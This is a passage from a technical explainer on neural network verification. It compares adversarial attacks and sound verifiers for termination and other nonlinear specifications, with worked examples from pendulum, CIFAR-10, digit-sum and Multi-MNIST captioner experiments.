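# Searching for counterexamples to test whether a model meets a specification: attacks, proofs and termination accuracy

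## What a counterexample at one test input shows

Neural network verification is the study of whether a trained network meets a stated condition, called the specification, on every input in some set, including inputs the network has never been run on. For a program that writes captions for photographs, a specification might require that the caption ends within twenty words, even if someone has slightly altered the photograph. An attack checks this by searching for a slightly altered photograph whose caption exceeds twenty words. Any such photograph is a counterexample. A verifier tries to prove that no counterexample exists.

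The idea of proving such things comes from work on ordinary programs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, who proved that a small factorial routine always stops and always returns the right answer. Nobody can prove that a captioning model always returns a correct caption, because there is no mathematical definition of one. Albarghouthi instead proposes verifying particular properties that a good model ought to have. Stopping in time is one such property, and it can be stated exactly.

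### How a sequence model comes to a stop

A sequence model produces its output one token at a time. Each token is a word, part of a word or digit from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. One token in the vocabulary, the end token, signals that the output is finished.

The simplest way to choose a token from these scores is greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest logit, feeds it back into the model, and goes on to the next step. Suppose a toy captioner has only "dog", "runs" and the end token to choose from. It has already written "dog", and at the second step the logits are 0.3, 2.1 and 1.9, so greedy decoding picks "runs". If a faint change to the image had raised the end token's logit by 0.3, to 2.2, the caption would have stopped after one word. A change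 that lowers the end token's logit can make a caption continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so each input has exactly one output and that output has one length. Write ℓ(x) for the number of the step at which the end token first appears on input x. The termination specification, for a set of inputs S and a length limit K, is then

ℓ(x) ≤ K for every x in S.

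Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019) set out this specification for captioning and translation models in *Knowing When to Stop*. They number the steps from 0, so their ℓ(x) counts the tokens before the end token, and the same K allows one more step than it does here. The limit K makes violations easy to check, because K steps of decoding show whether the model meets the specification on any one input. Without a limit, a model that is still writing after a million steps might yet stop.

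A single number, m(x), can measure how close an input x comes to breaking the specification. At each of the first K steps, the logit of the end token is subtracted from the highest logit among the ordinary tokens, and m(x) is the smallest of these K differences. If m(x) is positive, some ordinary token had a higher logit than the end token at every step, so the output ran past the limit. If m(x) is negative, the end token had the highest logit at least once, so the model stopped. Wang and colleagues build their verifier around this quantity.

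### The set around a test input

Albarghouthi writes a specification as a precondition, which picks out the inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must meet. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but makes the postcondition false. For termination, the precondition is that x belongs to S, a set somebody has to choose, and the postcondition is ℓ(x) ≤ K.

The usual choice is the perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of a test input that the specification covers. For images, Wang and colleagues scale every pixel to lie between −1 and 1 and allow each pixel to change by at most δ. For sentences of n tokens, they allow an attacker to replace δn tokens, rounded up to a whole number, with any others from the vocabulary, without changing the sentence's length.

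Both sets are far too large to check one member at a time. The translation model that Wang and colleagues attacked has an input vocabulary of 36,548 tokens. If a sentence has ten tokens and δ is 0.3, an attacker may change three of them. There are 120 ways to choose the three positions and nearly 49 trillion ways to fill them, for a total of about 5.9 quadrillion sentences. Checking them all at a thousand translations a second would take more than 180,000 years.

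Attacks therefore search selectively. The standard attack for images is projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input would push the model hardest towards a violation. It then takes a step in that direction, moves the input back to the nearest point of the perturbation set if the step has left it, and repeats. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) writes the step as x ← Proj(x + η·dF/dx), where F is positive exactly when the input breaks the specification, η is the step size and Proj is the move back into the set. An output length is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so an attack on termination has to maximise a smoother quantity computed from the logits.

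### What follows when each method succeeds or fails

If an attack succeeds, the specification is false at that test input, whether the attack found the counterexample by a lucky guess or by gradient steps. Anyone who has the model can check the counterexample by running the model on it. One counterexample doesn't show how common violations are. The specification is a claim about every member of the perturbation set, so one violation among 5.9 quadrillion sentences refutes it, even if the model handles all the others correctly.

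The annual competition for verification tools works on this principle. Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), when two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation. It must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on that input themselves, ignoring any output the tool reported. However, in 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine and met it on another, because the machines rounded their arithmetic differently. They published two sets of results, one strict and one with a tolerance of a millionth.

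A failed attack does not show whether a model meets its specification. In a toy example from Albarghouthi's book, the function adds 1 to its input, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. Every x above 0 and up to 0.1 is a counterexample. If an attack draws a thousand random values between −100 and 0.1, each draw has about a one in a thousand chance of being a counterexample, so the attack finds none more than a third of the time. A gradient search would find one immediately here, because the function always increases. Neural networks do not have such a simple shape, and Qin and colleagues point out that a gradient search can settle on a point that is only the worst in its neighbourhood, which makes a false specification look true.

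SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, treats a failed search as a proof. It spreads sample points evenly through the permitted inputs, refines the most extreme ones, and reports that no violation exists if it has seen none. Its developer describes that verdict as high-confidence but unsound. In the strict scoring by Kaulen and colleagues, SobolBox had 55 results that were wrong or lacked a counterexample. With the tolerance of a millionth, which let in more counterexamples from other tools, its count rose to 437, while the next highest count was 20. All 382 of the added results were verdicts of "no violation". The violations missed in those cases are borderline by construction, so they are little evidence of how SobolBox would do on blatant ones.

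If a sound verifier returns a proof, the specification is true at that test input for every member of the perturbation set, so no attack, including any invented later, can succeed there. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. A verifier that is sound in theory can be unsound when implemented, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) mentions solvers whose heuristics break soundness.

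If a verifier fails to return a proof, the specification may still be true. The verifier may have run out of time or used too coarse an approximation. Many verifiers push a whole set of inputs through the network at once and compute only an outer bound on the possible outputs. For example, the function x − x is always 0, but if x can be anywhere between 0 and 1, a method that tracks only the range of each term finds that both terms lie between 0 and 1, and so their difference lies between −1 and 1. This method cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though it does. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that a solver of this kind may even return "violated" for a specification that holds. This false alarm comes with no concrete input that could be run to check it, so it should be counted as a failure to prove the specification. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep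 Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, states the general rule that a sound verifier misses no violation but may raise false alarms.

A complete verifier avoids this because, given enough time, it returns either a proof or a counterexample. Definitions of "complete" vary. *No Soundness in the Real World* counts a method as complete if it recognises every true property, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time for any network, which is closer to the sense here. The time needed can be very long, since the problem is NP-hard and a complete method may have to search exhaustively in the worst case. In 2019 Qin and colleagues reported that such methods had not scaled beyond networks of a few thousand parameters. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but they are still run with time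 limits. The competition gives each tool 116 seconds for a property of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network on which the original runs took anything from seconds to days. If a complete verifier runs out of time, its user learns no more than they would from an incomplete one.

The competition penalizes wrong answers but not undecided cases. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns 0, and an incorrect result loses 150 points.

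The specification holds if the largest value of m(x), defined above, over the perturbation set is below zero. Every input that an attack tries gives a lower bound on this maximum, and an input with m(x) above zero is a counterexample. A verifier computes an upper bound on the maximum, and an upper bound below zero proves that the specification holds. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, likewise treats verification as an optimisation problem in which incomplete methods compute a conservative bound on the worst case. A test input stays undecided as long as zero lies between the lower and upper bounds.

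### Why the true share lies between two measured shares

People rarely care about a single test input, so they run the attack and the verifier on many and report two shares. The verified accuracy is the share of test inputs with a proof, and the adversarial accuracy is the share for which the attack found no counterexample. When the specification is about stopping, these are called verified termination accuracy and adversarial termination accuracy. The share of test inputs at which the specification is actually true, which is what people want to know, lies between the two.

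The ordering takes three lines to derive. Let P be the test inputs with a proof, T those at which the specification is true, and U those at which the attack found nothing. A sound verifier proves only true things, so every member of P belongs to T. A genuine counterexample makes the specification false, so no member of T can have one, and every member of T belongs to U. Hence P ⊆ T ⊆ U, and dividing the size of each set by the number of test inputs gives

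verified accuracy ≤ true accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

Nominal termination accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs on which the model stops in time, can go at the top of the chain. The perturbation set includes the unaltered input, so if the model overruns on that input, it is a counterexample. Adversarial accuracy therefore cannot exceed nominal accuracy, as long as the attack also tries the unaltered input.

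The derivation assumes several things that can go wrong in practice:

- The verifier is sound, in its actual arithmetic as well as on paper.
- Somebody has replayed each counterexample on the model itself, since an input that fools only an approximation of the model shows nothing.
- The attack and the verifier used the same perturbation set, length limit and decoding rule.

The effect of a mismatch of the last sort depends on its direction. If the attack's perturbation set is smaller than the verifier's, the inequality still holds, because a model that meets the specification on the larger set also meets it on the smaller one. But the two figures no longer bound the same quantity, and the gap between them is too wide. A more lenient K for the attack has the same effect. If the attack's set is larger, the inequality can fail, and adversarial accuracy may drop below verified accuracy even if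 nobody made an error. A change of decoding rule is worse, since a proof about greedy decoding does not apply to a model that picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities.

When everything matches, accuracy under attack should be no lower than certified accuracy, which gives a simple check on a verifier. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports results from running AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on its image classifiers at several perturbation sizes. Accuracy under attack was always higher than certified accuracy, which the paper presents as a sign that its certification was correct. This sign is rather weak, because the totals can be in the right order even if some individual input has both a proof and a counterexample, and one such input is enough to show that something is broken. Comparing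 the attack and certification results input by input would reveal any such inputs without further attacks or proofs.

### One hundred test inputs

Suppose a verifier proves the specification at 60 of 100 test inputs and an attack finds counterexamples at 25 others, leaving 15 undecided. Verified accuracy is 60%. Adversarial accuracy is 75%, because the attack found no counterexample at the 60 proven inputs or the 15 undecided ones. The true accuracy lies between 60%, if the specification is false at all the undecided inputs, and 75%, if it is true at all of them. The results don't show where in that range it falls.

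More work narrows the gap from both sides. If a longer attack finds four more counterexamples, the upper bound falls to 71%. If a tighter verifier then proves the specification at six more inputs, the lower bound rises to 66%, and five inputs remain undecided. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that for image classifiers, stronger attacks lower the reported accuracy and so tighten the upper bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) recommends complete verifiers for inputs on which attacks find no counterexample and incomplete verifiers prove nothing.

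The model is safe on between 60% and 75% of the inputs, because the verifier has proved it safe on 60% and the attack has found counterexamples on 25%. A reader who sees only the attack's 75% may take the model to be safe on all of that share, and one who sees only the verifier's 60% may suppose that it fails on the other 40%.

Apart from the undecided inputs, the results are also uncertain because the 100 test inputs are only a sample. Wang and colleagues, for instance, drew 100 at random from a larger dataset for most of their attacks, and another draw would have given somewhat different figures. If adversarial accuracy is 75% on the 100 inputs, a standard formula (the Wilson interval, at 95% confidence) gives a range of about 66% to 82% for the accuracy the same attack would leave across the whole population sampled. For the 60 proofs, the same formula gives about 50% to 69%.

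The two kinds of doubt respond to different remedies. With 1,000 test inputs and the same proportions, the range around 75% shrinks to roughly 72% to 78%, yet 15% of the inputs are still undecided and the gap between 60% and 75% is as wide as before. A perfect verifier would close that gap and leave the sampling error where it was. Somebody who wants one cautious range for the true accuracy in the population has to take the bottom of the lower interval and the top of the upper one, which in the example with 100 inputs runs from about 50% to 82%. That is a good deal wider than "between 60% and 75%", and published results seldom spell it out. [Wide ranges of this kind also presuppose that the test inputs came from the population at random.]

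Generalizing from test inputs to a population can require further assumptions when the specification involves correct labels. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a classifier's verified accuracy is a lower bound on its expected accuracy against an attacker limited to small perturbations. One is that inputs with different true labels are at least a certain distance apart. A termination specification has no labels, so it doesn't need that assumption.

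### What lies outside the tested sets

Even a verified accuracy of 100% covers only the perturbation sets around the test inputs, so no proof applies to a new photograph that lies farther than δ from all of them. The statistics above give some reason to expect similar behaviour on new photographs from the same source, but this is an estimate about a population, and it no longer applies once users send photographs of another kind.

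Some specifications don't refer to test inputs. One specification for the collision-avoidance network applies whenever the other aircraft is slow and more than 55,947 feet away and one's own aircraft is fast. It requires the network's score for doing nothing to stay below a threshold. A proof of this specification covers all of these situations. This is feasible partly because the network has five inputs with physical meanings. An image network in the same competition takes 150,528 pixel values, and nobody knows how to write a precondition that includes all photographs and excludes noise.

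The specification may also be wrong. A captioner that emits the end token at the first step on every input produces only empty captions, yet it meets the termination specification for every K, with a verified accuracy of 100%. The perturbation set can also be wrong, sometimes because it is too large. For one of the competition's benchmarks, the designers turned many rewordings of a sentence into points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier has to cover the whole box, and a counterexample in one corner need not correspond to any sentence a person could type. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification. He adds that coming up with the properties for the collision-avoidance network takes an expert on such systems, and even the expert may miss some cases.

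## Three specifications for feed-forward networks: energy, label distance and digit sums

Until 2019, most work on verifying neural networks dealt with one kind of specification, that a classifier keep its answer when someone slightly alters the image. Qin and colleagues at DeepMind set out to prove other properties. They used feed-forward networks, which always stop because they pass an input once through a fixed series of layers. The sign of a single differentiable function determines whether each of their specifications is met, which makes both the attack and the proof easy to follow.

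### Writing the requirement as a function

The function F takes the network's input x and its output y = f(x). The specification is

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x in S, where y = f(x),

and a positive F is a violation. For a classifier that must keep its label, F is the logit of a wrong label minus the logit of the right one, which is linear in the output. Qin and colleagues chose three specifications that are not linear.

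One of their networks takes a damped pendulum's horizontal position w, height h and angular velocity ω, and predicts the same three quantities a tenth of a second later. The energy of a pendulum of mass m and length l is E = mgh + ½ml²ω², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. F is the predicted energy minus the present energy, which should not be positive because friction can only remove energy.

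The next specification concerns a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some mistakes matter less than others, so Qin and colleagues took distances between labels from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. For an image with true label i, the specification is

Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j|x) ≤ 0.23,

where d(i, j) is the distance between labels i and j, and P(j|x) is the probability that the network gives to label j. No two vehicles and no two animals are more than 0.22 apart, while every vehicle is at least 0.26 from every animal. A network that is certain a truck is a ship therefore meets the specification, and one that is certain the truck is a dog breaks it. But the specification limits only an average. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 85% and "truck" 15% has an expected distance of 0.221, so it passes.

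The last specification is for a system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up, as an accounting program might. For two digits, the expected absolute error of the sum must be at most 1. If the digits are 3 and 4, and the system always reads the 4 correctly but misreads the 3 as an 8 with probability 0.1, the expected error is 0.5 and the specification holds. If that probability is 0.3, the expected error is 1.5 and the specification fails. Two mistakes can also cancel, since reading 3 and 4 as 4 and 3 leaves the sum unchanged.

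### Searching for a positive F

The attack uses the projected gradient descent described earlier, but its steps try to increase F. It starts from a random point in the perturbation set. If a step moves any input value more than δ from the original, the attack moves that value back to the limit. If F becomes positive, the current input is a counterexample.

If F were concave in x, this search would be reliable, because a concave function has no lower peaks or flat stretches where the search could stop short of the maximum. Even a tiny network can fail to be concave. One example has a single input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1). Its output, y = h₁ − h₂, is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

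Suppose the specification is y ≤ 0.4. Every x between 0.4 and 0.6 violates it. An attack that starts at 0.2 moves towards those inputs, but one that starts at −0.5 never moves because the gradient there is zero.

To reduce this risk, Qin and colleagues restarted their attack from 20 random points. In the toy network, half of all starting points lead to a violation, so all 20 restarts would fail only about one time in a million. If only 1% of starting points led to a violation, all 20 would fail about 82% of the time. For a real image network, nobody knows in advance what percentage of starting points lead to a violation.

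### Bounding F from above

The verifier first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the value z entering each unit, working layer by layer from the permitted range of inputs. If z can be either negative or positive, the verifier loosens the ReLU by letting the unit's output be any number that is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). On a graph, these conditions form a triangle that contains the true ReLU curve. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is already a straight line between l and u and needs no loosening.

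Qin and colleagues loosen the specification in the same way, by enclosing all possible combinations of x, y and the value of F in a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A solver then looks for the largest value of F that all the loosened rules permit. Unlike the attack, the solver cannot get stuck at a lower peak, because the set is convex and the quantity to maximise is linear.

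In the toy network, the value entering h₁ lies between −1 and 1, so the loosened rule allows h₁ to be as large as (x + 1)/2. At x = 0.5 this is 0.75, while h₂ can still be 0. The loosened maximum of y is therefore 0.75, although the true maximum is 0.5.

If the specification is y ≤ 0.8, the solver's maximum for F is −0.05. The combinations that the solver considered include everything the real network can do, so the real F can never exceed −0.05, which proves that the network meets the specification.

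If the specification is y ≤ 0.6, the solver returns a maximum of 0.15, at x = 0.5. Running the network on 0.5 gives an output of 0.5, which meets the specification. The solver had paired x = 0.5 with h₁ = 0.75, a value the real unit does not take at that input. A positive maximum therefore leaves the test input undecided. Running the network on the x that the solver returns is still worthwhile, because x is a counterexample if the network's actual output makes F positive.

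The label-distance specification contains exponentials, because the network computes P(j|x) by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all of them. Multiplying through by that sum removes the division and leaves

Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − 0.23) ≤ 0,

where dⱼ is short for d(i, j). Qin and colleagues replace each exponential with the region between its curve and the straight line joining the curve's two ends. If a logit can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the loosened exponential at 0 can be as large as 1.54, against a true value of 1. If the logit can lie only between −0.1 and 0.1, the limit at 0 is 1.005. A larger δ widens all these ranges, so proofs become harder to obtain as the perturbation set grows.

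Energy involves squares and products, so the researchers used a relaxation that takes more computation and includes a condition (positive semidefiniteness) tying all the products together. On one pendulum network, adding that condition allowed them to prove the specification for only 0.9% more test points at radii up to 0.02, and for 4.8% more at larger radii. The computation it requires grows quadratically with the number of inputs and outputs, and they tested it on a network of just 120 parameters. The label-distance proofs needed only linear conditions and took 3 to 10 seconds per image on a desktop computer, for a network of 860,000 parameters.

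### The measured shares

Qin and colleagues call the verified accuracy a "verification bound" and the adversarial accuracy an "adversarial bound". The true share lies between the two, so they use the gap to judge how conservative the verifier is. For CIFAR-10 and the digit sums, they plot both shares against δ but give a number only for the gap.

On CIFAR-10, the gap stayed below 0.9 percentage points for every δ up to 6/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel. So however weak the attack was, the specification was true but unproven on fewer than 0.9% of test images. This doesn't show that the verifier would be as precise on a harder specification, because many images may have been far from breaking the label-distance specification, in which case even a loose bound would have been enough. The paper reports a verified accuracy of 93.5% for label distance, without stating the radius. The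 stricter requirement that the label stay the same could be verified on only 24.61% of test images at a radius of 8/255.

The digit-sum network had two layers and 15,880 parameters. For two digits, the main text gives a gap below 1.5 points at radii up to 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255. An appendix gives 4.2 and 19.9 points for the same network, and the paper does not explain the difference. Qin and colleagues suspected that the relaxation loosened because the specification multiplies the probabilities of the separate digits.

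The appendix also covers longer sums. At 6/255 the gap between adversarial and verified accuracy was 49.7 points for three digits and 51.8 for four. This small increase is a poor measure of how much harm the fourth digit did, because only 53.3% of the four-digit sums met the specification even on unaltered images. Adversarial accuracy could not exceed that figure, so verified accuracy was at most 1.5%, and the gap could barely have grown however loose the relaxation became. Comparing the bounds on F itself avoids this problem. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) does something similar for image classifiers, by averaging the attack's and the verifiers' bounds on the worst-case margin between labels.

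The pendulum's state has only three dimensions, so Qin and colleagues could search a fine grid of 239,000 points, which gave them a better comparison than a gradient attack. At a radius of 0.02, which corresponds to shifting the pendulum by about a centimetre and its angular velocity by 0.2 radians per second, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of test points. The verifier proved the specification for 70.00%, about 4 percentage points fewer.

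The grid search is a very thorough attack, although they describe it as exhaustive verification. A violation could lie between two grid points unless a bound on how fast F can change between them rules it out, and they report no such bound.

Their figures for a radius of 0.06 are inconsistent. They report a gap of 22.05 points and, elsewhere, a verified accuracy of 64.16% for the same network, which would put the grid's share at 86.21%. But the share was 73.98% at a radius of 0.02, and a larger perturbation set cannot raise it. The gap would be consistent with their other pendulum network, whose verified accuracy at 0.06 was 34.53%, but they say that these experiments used only the first network.

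### How much of a gap comes from the attack

A small gap means that the attack and the verifier are both close to the truth. A wide gap could come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both. Finding out which requires the true share, which a complete verifier can compute if it finishes. The complete verifiers of the time could not do this for the specifications above. For instance, the method in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* handles only properties built from linear conditions, though the paper reports exact results for whether handwritten-digit classifiers keep the right label.

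*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) made a similar comparison, using the tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately. For ReLUs, this is the triangle relaxation that Qin and colleagues used. The networks below, like Qin and colleagues' image networks, were all trained to be easy to verify. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the adversarial accuracy minus the true accuracy, compared with the whole gap.

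| Source and network | δ | Adversarial accuracy | True accuracy | Verified accuracy | Part of the gap due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% | 0.27 of 1.71 points |
| Same network type | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% | 9.76 of 23.27 points |
| Salman and colleagues, two hidden layers | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 1.06 of 3.85 points |
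| Same network type | 0.3 | 42.71% | 40.15% | 39.83% | 2.56 of 2.88 points |

The attack accounts for about 42% of the gap in the second row and almost 90% in the last row. Treating the whole gap in the last row as the verifier's looseness would overstate that looseness ninefold.

For networks not trained to be easy to verify, the proof can account for much more of the gap. Salman and colleagues found a gap of about 45 points for an ordinarily trained network at a radius of 0.03. Their exact solver ran out of time on many images, but it resolved enough of them to show that the proof caused at least 17 of those points. The cause of the remaining 28 or so was not determined. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, and they concluded that relaxing layers separately sets a limit that faster solvers cannot overcome. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past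 this limit with a tighter relaxation of individual units.

This evidence makes Qin and colleagues' explanation for the digit sums plausible. Their largest radius, 6/255, is only about 0.024 on the scale of the table, and the attack missed little at small radii. But keeping a label is a different specification from limiting the error of a sum, and their 20 restarts may have worked less well on the sums. A longer attack on the undecided sums would have tested the explanation directly.

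*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) later showed that even AutoAttack, a much stronger attack, does not always find the smallest successful perturbation. A verifier-guided search started from the smallest perturbations AutoAttack had found for 120 digit-recognition cases and found smaller ones in 53.3% of the cases. These were 26.3% smaller on average.

### The models with lower verified accuracy

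Qin and colleagues also asked whether verified accuracy could reveal faults that ordinary testing misses. They trained two pendulum networks, B only to predict the next state and A with an added penalty for getting the energy wrong. B had a slightly lower test error, 0.054 against 0.072 for A, but at a radius of 0.06 its verified accuracy was only 34.53%, compared with 64.16% for A.

They then fed each network its own predictions for 200 steps. A's pendulum followed the simulator closely and came to rest hanging straight down, while B's kept swinging.

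B's behaviour is a real failure that its low test error did not reveal, but it does not necessarily violate the energy specification. A pendulum whose energy stays exactly constant would meet the specification, because it never gains energy, yet it would swing for ever. It is also unclear how much verification contributed, because the energy penalty could have produced both the better long-run predictions and the higher verified accuracy. Comparing networks with the same training objective but different verified accuracies would help to separate these effects.

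For label distance, the two classifiers had verified accuracies of 93.5% and 84.3%. Qin and colleagues blended photographs of an aeroplane, a ship and a truck in varying proportions and mapped the label each classifier gave to every blend. The classifier with the higher verified accuracy gave vehicle labels more consistently, while the maps also contained regions labelled bird, cat or frog. These maps cover a few chosen photographs, and most blends lie far outside the perturbation sets that the verifier checked. They show the kind of mistake the specification was meant to limit, but not how often it occurs. The paper reports no comparable test for the digit sums.

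## A digit captioner checked by both attack and proof

Qin and colleagues tested networks that pass each input through their layers once. A captioner instead runs the same network repeatedly, and each token it chooses affects the logits at every later step. Wang and colleagues attacked a small captioner and built a verifier for it, which they believed was the first for recurrent models with variable-length outputs.

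### The images and the model

The images come from Multi-MNIST, a dataset built from the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection. Each image is 28 pixels high and 112 pixels wide and contains one, two or three digits at random horizontal positions, without overlaps. The correct caption lists the digits from left to right. The 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images use digits from separate parts of MNIST.

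An encoder with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers turns the image into 32 numbers. A recurrent decoder then produces the caption. At each step the decoder combines an input of 32 numbers with a hidden state, another 32 numbers that carry information over from earlier steps. From these it computes the next hidden state and a logit for every token. The first input is the encoder's output. Every later input is the embedding of the token just chosen, a list of 32 numbers fixed for that token. The image therefore influences later steps only through the hidden state and the tokens already chosen.

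After 300 training steps, the model had a test accuracy of 91.2%. It never wrote more than three digits for any training image. A misread digit does not break a termination specification. For example, if the model reads a 6 and a 1 as 6, 7, the caption is wrong but still ends on time.

### A substitute for output length

Suppose the model captions an image of a 6 and a 1 correctly. It writes "6", then "1", then the end token, so ℓ(x) = 3. A tiny change to one pixel changes the logits slightly, but the same three tokens almost always keep the highest logits. The length then stays at 3 and its gradient is zero, so an attack that followed the gradient of ℓ would never leave its starting point. The length can change only where two tokens tie for the highest logit, and there it jumps from one whole number to another, so it has no gradient.

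The logits do respond to tiny changes, so Wang and colleagues built a substitute from them. Their attack looks for an x that minimises

J(x) = Σₜ max(oₜ[end] − highest oₜ[z] among the other tokens z, −ε), for t = 1 to k.

Here oₜ[z] is the logit of token z at step t, k is the number of steps in the current output, and ε is a positive number. Each term is the end token's logit minus the highest digit logit, and any term below −ε counts as −ε. The sum only penalises stopping within the first k steps and contains no target length.

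The table shows the sum for three versions of the image, with invented logits and ε = 0.5. For example, at step 3 on the original image, the end token's logit is 4.0 and the highest digit logit is 3.2, a difference of 0.8.

| Image | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum without clipping | Sum with clipping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −8.0 | −3.0 | 0.8 | −10.2 | −0.2 | Stops at step 3 |
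| Altered image A | −12.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | −14.0 | 0.0 | Stops at step 3 |
| Altered image B | −6.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −7.6 | −1.5 | Continues past step 3 |

One positive difference is enough to end the output, because greedy decoding stops at the first step where the end token has the highest logit. The large negative differences at steps 1 and 2 cannot offset the positive one at step 3.

Without clipping, image A has the lowest sum, because the end token has become even less likely at step 1, where the model was never going to stop. Image B, the only counterexample, has the highest sum. Clipping reverses this order. Once a difference is below −0.5, lowering it further does not change the sum, so the gradient of that term is zero and the attack works only on the steps where the model stops or nearly stops. If a later change to the image raises the difference at step 2 above −0.5, its term affects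 the sum again.

The sum guarantees a longer output only if it falls below −(k − 1)ε, which is −1.0 here. If one term were zero or more, the other two could bring the sum no lower than −1.0. A negative sum above that threshold does not show that the output continues, since the original image has a sum of −0.2 and the model stops there. In practice it is easier to run the model and count the tokens.

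Wang and colleagues describe the substitute as differentiable in pieces, in the same sense as a ReLU. That comparison is slightly generous because a ReLU has a kink but is continuous, whereas this sum can jump. If a small change to the image makes "7" overtake "1" at step 2, the decoder receives a different embedding and all the logits at step 3 change at once. The gradient treats the chosen tokens as fixed, so it doesn't account for the jump, and a step that should have lowered the sum may raise it.

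### Ten thousand gradient steps and ten thousand random images

Wang and colleagues attacked 100 randomly chosen images, running 10,000 gradient steps on each with a learning rate of 0.0005. They also tried 10,000 random images from each perturbation set. The perturbation radii were 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with pixel values between −1 and 1. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a longer caption than the model gave the original image.

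Neither method found a longer caption at a radius of 0.01 or less. At larger radii, the gradient attack lengthened captions. For example, at a radius of 0.1, the caption 6, 1 became 6, 1, 1. At a radius of 0.25, the caption 3 became 3, 3, 5, 3. At the same radius, the caption 0, 7, 4 became 0, 1, 4, 3, with the 7 misread as a 1 and a 3 added.

Whether these captions are counterexamples depends on the length limit. The caption 6, 1, 1 is longer than the original, but it would satisfy a specification that allows three digits for every image. The two four-digit captions would violate it. Wang and colleagues plot output lengths of one to three digits at radii of 0.05 and 0.1, and up to four at 0.5. The results for this attack therefore cannot be used as an adversarial termination accuracy with one fixed limit.

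The random search's failure to find counterexamples at small radii is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose the difference at the last step were a weighted sum of the strip's 3,136 pixels, with weights of equal size. An ideal change would shift every pixel by δ in the direction that helps, but a random change shifts some pixels each way, so most of the effects cancel. The best of 10,000 random changes would typically achieve only about 4% of the ideal effect, while a gradient attack would find the ideal direction immediately. If none of 10,000 images drawn uniformly from a perturbation set has a longer caption, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of the images in the set do, but the specification allows none.

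The gradient attack's failure is more informative, and the attack probably had enough steps. At this learning rate, 10,000 steps can move a pixel across its whole range more than twice. However, the real model is not a weighted sum, and the paper mentions no restarts from other points, so the attack could have got stuck at a point where no small step helped.

The smallest perturbation sets are also very restrictive. MNIST stores each pixel as one of 256 grey levels, which are about 0.0078 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation set with a radius of 0.001 or 0.005 therefore contains no image that could be saved in the same format except the original. At 0.01, each pixel can change by one grey level.

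### Writing the captioner as an integer program

A failed attack could mean that the captioner is robust or that the search was too weak. Wang and colleagues designed their verifier to distinguish between the two. It uses a mixed-integer program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The constraints describe all the conditions a counterexample must meet. SCIP, an open-source, general-purpose solver, then looks for values that satisfy them all.

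The first constraints describe the perturbation set. Each pixel is a variable that must lie within δ of its original value. Convolutional and fully connected layers need no special treatment, because their outputs are linear functions of their inputs.

A ReLU is not linear, so it needs an extra variable b, which must be 0 or 1. If z is the value entering the unit, a is its output, and l and u are lower and upper limits on z, the constraints are

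a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·b and a ≤ z − l(1 − b).

Suppose l = −1 and u = 1. If z is 0.4, setting b = 1 forces a to be 0.4. Setting b = 0 would require a to be both at most 0 and at least 0.4, which is impossible. If z is −0.3, only b = 0 is possible and a must be 0. In both cases the constraints allow only the value that the ReLU produces.

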